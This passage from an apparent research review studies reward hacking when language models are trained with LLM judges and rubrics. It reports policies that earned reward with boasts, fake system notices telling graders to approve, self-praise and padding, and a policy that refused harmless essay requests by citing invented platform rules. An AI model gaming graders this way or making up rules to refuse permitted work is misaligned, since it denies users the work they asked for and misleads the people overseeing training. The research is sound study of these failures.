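The policy wrote the boast often enough to earn more than twice as many rewards from it as from the promise of a proof, and it exploited the boast first. A developer who tested only the judge would worry more about the promise. In the main runs, exploitation began at roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, so the team predicted that it would begin here around step 82, with a likely range of 44 to 153, and it began at step 60.

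In another run, 1.40% of responses were promises of a proof, and 1.87% were fake system notices telling the grader to approve the answer. The same judge accepted the notices only 30% of the time. The exposure was 3.2 for the promises and 1.4 for the notices. The policy exploited the promises first, although it wrote the notices more often.

### Why GRPO magnifies a rare success

Even three undeserved rewards among 256 responses can matter, because on hard problems an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group. GRPO then gives it a very large advantage, as with the lone bluff that RLR3's judge might accept. With the sample standard deviation used in these experiments, if the judge accepts a "{" and rejects the other seven attempts in a group of eight, the "{" gets an advantage of +2.47.

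On an easy problem, five of the other attempts might be correct. The "{" then gets +0.54, and so does each of the five real solutions. In general, if the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses, an accepted one gets

$$\hat{A} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges that accepted many of the patterns also accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of all responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

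A pattern must also score above the average response to be reinforced. The judge accepts the boast 61% of the time, much more often than it accepts an ordinary attempt at a hard problem. On easy problems, the judge accepts about 64% of all responses, so boasting does slightly worse than trying to solve the problem. This is bad for developers, who train on hard problems because models learn the most from them.

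### Fixing one flaw at a time

Lyu and colleagues also tested the kind of patching that Karpathy expected to fail. They repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy exploited another one instead. This delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as before. Patching a judge's most obvious flaw may therefore have no effect on training.

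Choosing a different judge worked better. xVerify, the smallest of the seven judges at half a billion parameters, accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs. It also graded the policy's ordinary answers about as accurately as the other judges did. Two newer judges, both Qwen models released in 2026, rejected most of the strings, but one accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems.

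An audit of exposure, which estimates how often the policy writes each pattern, takes about 5% as many responses as a training run, but it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six additional runs, the policy later switched to the other planted pattern, which the judge accepted more often. An audit also covers only patterns that someone has thought to look for.

The largest limitation is that the team planted the behaviour. The three control runs showed no exploitation. Every result also comes from one small policy trained for 300 steps on one kind of mathematics problem. The experiments give strong evidence about which of several available exploits a policy will adopt, but much less about how exploits first appear. Zhao's collapsed run shows that planting isn't always necessary. Its policy started from a pretrained model, which may write phrases such as "Thought process:" often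 enough for training to reinforce them.

### Biases that accompany good answers

Judges of essays and advice make subtler errors than rewarding punctuation. Earlier studies found that they favour long answers and answers containing flattery or self-praise. Mahmoud and colleagues have documented exploits in ordinary rubric training, but these biases are hard to study there because several act at once and nobody can observe an answer's true quality directly.

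Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding one known bias at a time. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against its rubric. A second copy checked for one particular habit and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

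Here b is 1 if the answer has the habit and 0 if not. A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.6 therefore scores 1.1 if it includes self-praise, more than a perfect answer without it. The policy trains on the biased score, while the researchers can see the clean one. The clean score comes from an LLM and has its own biases, but in a small check it differed from human scores by less than 0.1 on average.

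The team tested four habits: using particular words, closing with good wishes or reassurance, praising the answer itself, and following a fixed three-part format. They didn't test bonuses for length or flattery. They used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench), with one habit per run. They considered hacking to have started once the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the habit had become common among high-scoring answers.

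| Task | Rewarded habit | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Medical | Three-part format | Not observed | – |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing | Not observed | – |

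The odds ratio compares how often the habit appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the habit was more common in good ones. Within each task, the higher the ratio, the earlier the hacking began. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself spreads a habit that good answers already share, so the policy soon encounters the bonus. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so it took much longer to spread. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but it adds to Lyu's account because a harmless habit can become frequent before the judge's bias has had much effect. The team attributes the two runs without hacking to the habits being rare in those tasks, which also fits the idea of exposure.

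Weakening the bias delayed hacking but did not prevent it. On medical questions with the bonus for particular words, hacking began at step 70 when the bonus was 1.0, at step 91 when it was 0.5 and at step 133 when it was 0.3.

The late exploits did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On a separate test of instruction following, the three hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 31.7 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where another LLM judge compares answers, the policy that had learned self-praise on instruction tasks scored 10.5, slightly above its original 10.3. Rubric-ARM's policy also did well on Arena-Hard after learning to claim that it had followed instructions.

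### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the records of a run. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the clean scores or the name of the bias. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts how often the suspected habit appears, and searches for the step where it started to spread.

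The agent detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred. It estimated the start to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the three-part format spread gradually. A simpler monitor that examined 16 separate points in each run, one at a time, missed hacking in three of the six. General-purpose coding agents found it every time but estimated its start less accurately.

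The agent cost only about five cents per run, but the test had two weaknesses. The agent examined each log after training had finished, when the exploit was most obvious, and hacking can spread quickly during training. With the bonus for particular words on medical questions, the share of answers with the habit rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Every log also came from a hacked run, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Detecting an exploit also doesn't fix the judge, and the team didn't test a way to do that.

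### Judges that reason before scoring

A more ambitious remedy is to use a judge that reasons at length before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, then trained further with GRPO. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training policies on general requests, for up to 1,200 steps.

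The judges' agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, gave little warning of what would happen.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores fell as training continued |
| Same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Scores fell as training continued |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | No lasting improvement |
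| 4 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Very high scores |

Policies learned to exploit every judge that scored without reasoning. Their rewards from the training judge approached the maximum of 9 while their scores from the gold judge dropped. Larger judges only delayed this. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Rubrics made the judge more accurate but didn't prevent it either.

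When policies were trained with judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning, their gold scores rose along with their rewards, but at least one policy achieved this by exploiting both judges. When a user asked this policy, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B, for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to be successful, it replied that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The team inspected more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

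In this example, gpt-oss-120b concluded that the request broke the rules, that the refusal was correct, and that the answer deserved a 9, even though it had instructions to give very low marks to answers designed to win a high score. The team rewrote those instructions several times to target this trick, but the trick still worked.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the team's Arena-Hard tests. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. It added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to penalise the other answer for missing them.

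These policies had therefore hacked the gold judge too. One likely reason is that a judge trained to imitate another model's reasoning also learns that model's weaknesses, so an answer that fools the judge also fools the model it imitates. The judges that learned to reason without imitation agreed with the gold judge almost as often, but the exploits that worked on them didn't work on the gold judge. GPT-4.1 was fooled too, so the weakness extends beyond one model, though both judges come from OpenAI and may share some of their training.

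More reasoning by the judge improved results only as measured by the gold judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 40 tokens before scoring led to worse hacking than one that wrote about 200, and policies trained with the judge that wrote nearly 1,000 earned the highest gold scores. The fake refusals took a long time to appear. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply, so a 300-step experiment like Lyu's or Gunjal's would have ended before the policy learned its most effective trick.

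Liu and colleagues recommend training judges on adversarial examples, updating their prompts and rubrics during training, and using several judges together, but they didn't test these combinations. Their results suggest that judges used together should differ in how they learned to judge, since three models that imitate the same teacher could all accept the same fake refusal. Counting how often the policy refused harmless requests, or how many essays met the requested length, is much simpler and would also have revealed the problem without a judge model.

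## Whether higher rubric scores mean better answers

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers, even without a trick as blatant as a fake refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, separate two causes. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, which a more accurate judge would do less often. Or the rubric may omit something that matters, in which case a worse answer can score higher even if the judge makes no mistakes.

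### Credit that stronger judges refuse

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, it trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is cheap but makes many errors, and once with OpenAI's stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the model's answers, but its scores did not affect training. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between their scores comes from the grading.

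On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. It gave credit that the panel refused in 10.3% of cases and refused credit that the panel gave in 6.8%. The paper calls these false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since they and the agreement figure add up to 100%. The share of the judge's credit that was undeserved is therefore higher than 10.3%. If the panel accepted 30 of 100 criteria, for example, the judge would credit 23.2 of those and 10.3 others, so 31% of its credit would be undeserved.

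To follow such errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria for which the policy has just started to earn credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test question, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 training steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the criterion weighted 3 and one of those weighted 2, the rate is 5/12, or 42%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if any panel member accepts it.

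| Training judge | Subject | Undeserved credit before training, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, the weak judge gave most of its new credit for criteria that no panel member marked as met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

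The 65% figure doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's whole score was undeserved. The panel's scores for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate may also rise partly because the policy's answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria gain credit by chance. Once real improvement slows, these chance gains make up more of the new credit, and they probably include many borderline cases that a weak judge accepts and the panel rejects.

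The panel can also be wrong. The team compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using a score that averages accuracy on passes and fails. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did, and the weak judge was only 3 to 7 points worse. An expert might side with the training judge in some of the cases that count as exploitation. However, the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained to score well with these judges.

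### How judges misread criteria

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits, then sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. A criterion for the burn question, "recommends cool running water for 20 minutes", can illustrate all three groups.

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. It would credit an answer that recommends cool water but gives no time.
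- In 34.6%, it treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. It would credit "cool the burn thoroughly", on the assumption that this means water for long enough.
- In 29.4%, it accepted something on the same topic that wasn't what the criterion required, such as an ice pack.

The first kind of error persisted even though the grading prompt included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects, and they hardly changed during training. This suggests that rubric writers could prevent some errors by splitting compound criteria and specifying what satisfies each one, whichever judge they use.

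The team also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained policy scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge was still much better than no training, but the policy stopped improving on HealthBench less than halfway through the run, while the scores the weak judge gave it kept rising.

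A developer who can't afford a panel could find the stopping point with the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. A shrinking gap means the policy increasingly writes as if it had read the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained policy scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric in the prompt. But a policy that has fully absorbed a bad rubric would also have a small gap, so this method can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

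### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubrics themselves by comparing how the original model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge answered 500 questions. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without them. The models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

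| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete but lowered all their other ratings, especially conciseness. The three models rated the answers separately and agreed on whether completeness, accuracy, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had improved or worsened.

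Training with the stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The drop was also smaller when the same medical policy answered HealthBench questions. Its overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the judges preferred the original in 57% of the comparisons that both methods of judging could decide. The two kinds of judging therefore do disagree in these tests, but how much depends heavily on the training judge and the questions.

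### Why rubrics reward long answers

Most rubric criteria reward an answer for containing something. Mahmoud's team sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to mentioning facts, giving warnings or using a certain style, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't list every false, irrelevant or misleading thing a bad answer might contain.

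Suppose a policy considers adding a sentence. Let p be the chance that it meets a criterion of weight w, and q the chance that it breaks a criterion of weight v. If all the weights sum to W, the expected change in reward is

$$\Delta R = \frac{p\,w - q\,v}{W}$$

If no criterion covers what might be wrong with the sentence, v is zero, and adding the sentence raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. On the burn rubric, whose weights sum to 12, a sentence with a 5% chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 adds 0.0125 to the score on average, even if the sentence is more likely false than true. The policy gains by adding such sentences until it runs out of things to mention or reaches the length limit.

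The trained policy behaved much as this calculation predicts. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, but its success on the criteria for avoiding things slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, a criterion that a policy can meet by putting the same sentence in every answer. As the policy's answers to a question met more of the criteria for including things, they also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors came from making more claims.

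Penalties would make extra sentences riskier, but RubricHub reports that adding negative criteria lowered HealthBench scores. HealthBench may be a poor test of penalties, since 76.1% of its weight rewards including content.

### Are judges without rubrics a sound standard?

The case against the trained policy depends on the rubric-free verdicts, which also have weaknesses. The judges had instructions to rate an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a sensible rule for medical answers, but it also describes the main difference between the two models' answers, so it probably pushed the judges toward the original model. The team compared the judges with human experts only on verdicts about single criteria, not on choices between whole answers.

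The verdicts are also more credible because language model judges usually favour long answers, yet these judges preferred the shorter ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found the same reversal in medicine, with a different policy (Qwen3-4B) and two other judges. The table shows how often each judge, without a rubric, preferred the untrained model to one trained with ordinary rubric rewards.

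| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other almost always preferred the untrained one, so the conclusion depends on which judge a researcher chooses. For writing, both preferred the trained model nearly every time, but judges may be least reliable at judging writing. In *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author preferred human writing to a model's rewrites in 90% of blind comparisons, while a language model judge preferred the human version in 5%.

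*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers firmer evidence for medicine. HealthBench includes criteria that practising doctors agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these out of training and used them to measure what they call appropriateness. Training with a weighted sum of rubric criteria raised the policy's score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model still did the grading, but doctors set the criteria for appropriateness. The claim that rubric training can make answers worse is therefore well supported in medicine but still uncertain in science.

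### Stopping easy criteria from making up for hard ones

The two papers disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly blames the weighted sum, because it lets points gained on easy criteria make up for points lost on hard ones.

Its researchers tested this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test changed it by 0.3. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, name one more item and still earn a higher reward.

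Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups of criteria that belong together, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where to send the patient. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{W}\sum_k W_k\, m_k$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, $W$ is the total weight of the rubric, and $m_k$ is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and 0 if not. Each group also has a *failure clause* that cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a particular mistake, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains.

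In the burn rubric, recommending cool water and not recommending butter could form one group worth 7 points, and saying when to see a doctor and suggesting a covering could form another worth 5. An answer that recommended both cool water and butter earned 0.42 under the weighted sum but would earn 0 with these groups. Grouping also loses information. Answer A said when to see a doctor and answer B didn't, but both would earn 7/12 because A didn't suggest a covering and so failed the second group.

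The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine.

| How the reward uses the criteria | Appropriateness | Ordinary HealthBench rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
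| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Lowering the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, which supports the paper's explanation. But ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. The groups' scores are still added together, so the policy can make up for failing one group by completing another. The failure clauses also cover faults that no criterion mentioned, and removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, so Mahmoud's explanation seems to be partly right too.

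The second-to-last row shows implicit aggregation, which Gunjal and colleagues had already found to work best. In medicine it did as well as ProRubric without rewriting the rubrics. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler changes. ProRubric beat the weighted sum by an average of 1.3 points across seven benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model, and by 1.8 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

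Plain imitation did better than any of these rewards in medicine. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's sample answers raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same score as ProRubric on the ordinary rubrics. This rise shows that the reward, not the training questions, caused the fall in appropriateness seen with reinforcement learning. But imitation also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

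### Changing the rubric at every step

A policy can also exploit a rubric because the rubric stays the same throughout training. Once the policy learns that a tidy bulleted summary earns credit for being well organised, adding one earns that credit on every question at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at each training step. All the answers to a question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly, and tests use the full rubric. The judge already grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

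Dropping criteria doesn't change which answers do best on average, but it makes the reward less steady for answers that depend on a single criterion. If the method drops each criterion with probability f, the variance this adds to an answer's lead over its group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's verdict on criterion k exceeds the group's average. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 because of four criteria that give it 1 point each. With f at 50%, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The first answer gets either its whole lead or nothing, so training should reinforce it less reliably. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation.

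They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the models' answers using rubrics from benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
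|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline late in training but hardly changed the best score. Without it, the science policy peaked near step 200 and then lost 21.5 points, and by late in training every answer ran to the length limit, with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropping half the criteria only reduced the loss to 16.4 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would give a science model about 10 points better than continuing to train with dropout. Stopping in time requires either occasional checks with a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token, or a free signal such as the self-internalization gap. Dropout is most useful for developers who might train too long.

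The results with smaller models were less consistent. At 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria made no difference in medicine. At 8 billion, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left. An existing method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ did worse still, perhaps because it increased the reward from criteria that the policy was already learning to exploit.

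Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the policy loses that reward only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, so the reward disappears half the time. Block Dropout further improved the stronger judge's scores for both subjects and at every model size. But each condition had only one training run. The stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so these tests can't show whether dropout helps with what the rubrics omit.

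### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding a rubric's omissions before any policy can exploit them. A language model writes an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and another model confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric to catch it. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

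In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the name, and the revised one also checks the location. An answer with a false population could still pass the revised rubric. The method is limited because each revision covers a fault that the attacker thought of, and the policy may find others.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The revised rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. The method worked well only when the attacker wrote out a complete bad answer. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy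 was 71.7%, and some of the resulting revisions probably penalised good answers.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small policies on 2,000 ordinary chat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The two exceptions were the 7-billion-parameter policy's scores before correction for length and formatting. After correction, RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9% on one benchmark and 56.6% to 55.0% on the other. This suggests that its policies gained less from padding, but it is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. GPT-4.1 judged these tests, and other policies have fooled it with invented rules. The researchers also didn't track whether answers got worse as training continued.

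### Rubrics that must prefer the expert

Researchers at Meta start with writing by experts and revise the rubrics until the rubrics favour that writing. They announced the method in September 2026. Meta's October 30 report, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), presents it as a way to improve how AI research agents write. The detailed figures below come from *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026), a news article about the September announcement.

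The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Without a rubric, judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 wrote in the usual way, the model's version scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward broad coverage and to penalise experts for leaving things out on purpose, much as the medical rubrics rewarded completeness.

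Meta's method revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert's passage scores higher than the model's. It then trains a policy with the new rubrics and repeats the process against the improved policy. In a preliminary test on 52 sections from 13 papers, the expert's average score went from 4.2 below the model's to 2.76 above it over seven rounds of revision. The method assumes that the expert's version is better. If the revised rubrics reward an expert's style more than the quality of the writing, the policy will learn the style.

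The team trained Qwen3.5-27B this way on three kinds of writing. On scales where human writing scores 10, the model reached 9.6 for sections of papers. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia articles, where GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. These scores come from the method's own rubrics, which the researchers acknowledge may favour their model.

The human evidence consists of 38 blind judgements. Researchers comparing versions of sections from their own papers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons, and readers of stories did so in 19 of 20. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they show only that training improved on the original Qwen model. Neither test compared the policy with the experts it was meant to match, or with a policy trained on ordinary rubrics. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless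 claimed that "we've solved the AI slop problem" when announcing the work.

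## How accurate and consistent judges' scores are

Most of the evidence for and against rubric training comes from judges' scores, so their quality matters. A judge *agrees with experts* if it gives the verdicts they would give. It is *consistent* if its verdict stays the same when the prompt's wording, the answer format or the rest of the rubric changes. It is *calibrated* if its scores match the actual share of correct answers, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct.

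A judge can have one of these properties without the others. If half of all answers are correct, a judge that scores every answer 0.5 is perfectly consistent and calibrated, but its scores give GRPO no training signal. Scoring correct answers 0.99 and wrong ones 0.98 gives GRPO as much signal as an answer key would, even though those scores are badly calibrated.

### How wrong verdicts weaken a reward

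Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share $a$ of the criteria an answer doesn't meet, and wrongly rejects a share $b$ of the criteria it does meet. If the answer truly meets a share $p$ of its criteria, the judge will on average credit

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a = a + p\,(1-a-b)$$

Suppose an answer meets a share $p$ = 0.30 of its criteria, and the judge passes unmet criteria at a rate of $a$ = 0.10 and fails met ones at a rate of $b$ = 0.07. The measured score is then $a + (1-a-b)p$ = 0.349. An answer that meets half of its criteria would score 0.515, so the measured difference between the two answers is 0.166, while the real difference is 0.20. Subtracting the scores cancels the constant $a$, but the real difference is still multiplied by $1-a-b$, here 0.83. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the same effect in GRPO. If $a$ and $b$ add up to 1,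 the verdicts contain no information, and if they add up to more, training pushes the policy the wrong way.

Mahmoud and colleagues report GPT-4o-mini's error rates as shares of all verdicts, 10.3% and 6.8%, so the rates must be converted for this formula. If 30 of every 100 criteria were truly met, $a$ would be 14.7%, $b$ would be 22.7%, and the factor would be 0.63.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the effect on GRPO when the reward is a single pass or fail. Let $p$ now be the share of the policy's attempts that are right. The average advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by

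$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q\,(1-q)}}$$

At $p$ = 0.30, a perfect judge gives a gap of 2.18 and the judge above gives 1.74, about a fifth less. A judge whose only error is accepting 10% of wrong attempts gives 1.86, while one whose only error is rejecting 10% of right attempts gives 2.03. Both have a factor of 0.9, but false accepts reduce the gap more because, when most attempts are wrong, they also increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

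*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tested the effect of adding random errors to the answer check while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Averaged over three runs and six benchmarks, the model scored 48.4 with a clean check, 47.8 with 10% false rejects and 46.8 with 10% false accepts. Random errors at these rates slow learning only a little.

Errors that depend on an answer's style can do more harm, because they can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose the judge has the error rates above for plainly written answers, but for confident ones it wrongly accepts 35% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects only 2% of met ones. A plain answer that meets half of its criteria still scores 0.515, but a confident answer that meets only 40% scores 0.602, so training reinforces the worse answer.

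### Which errors GRPO cancels

GRPO ignores some errors completely. Suppose a judge's scores are all too high by a constant $d$ and stretched by a positive factor $c$. The group's mean changes from $\mu$ to $c\mu + d$ and its standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $c\sigma$, so the advantage is

$$\frac{(c\,r_i + d) - (c\,\mu + d)}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A harsh judge and a generous one therefore produce the same update if their scores differ only in this way. Similarly, in the first derivation, if $a$ and $b$ are the same for every answer in a group, the expected scores are the true scores, shifted and compressed, and the only judge error that affects the policy is the random scatter around them.

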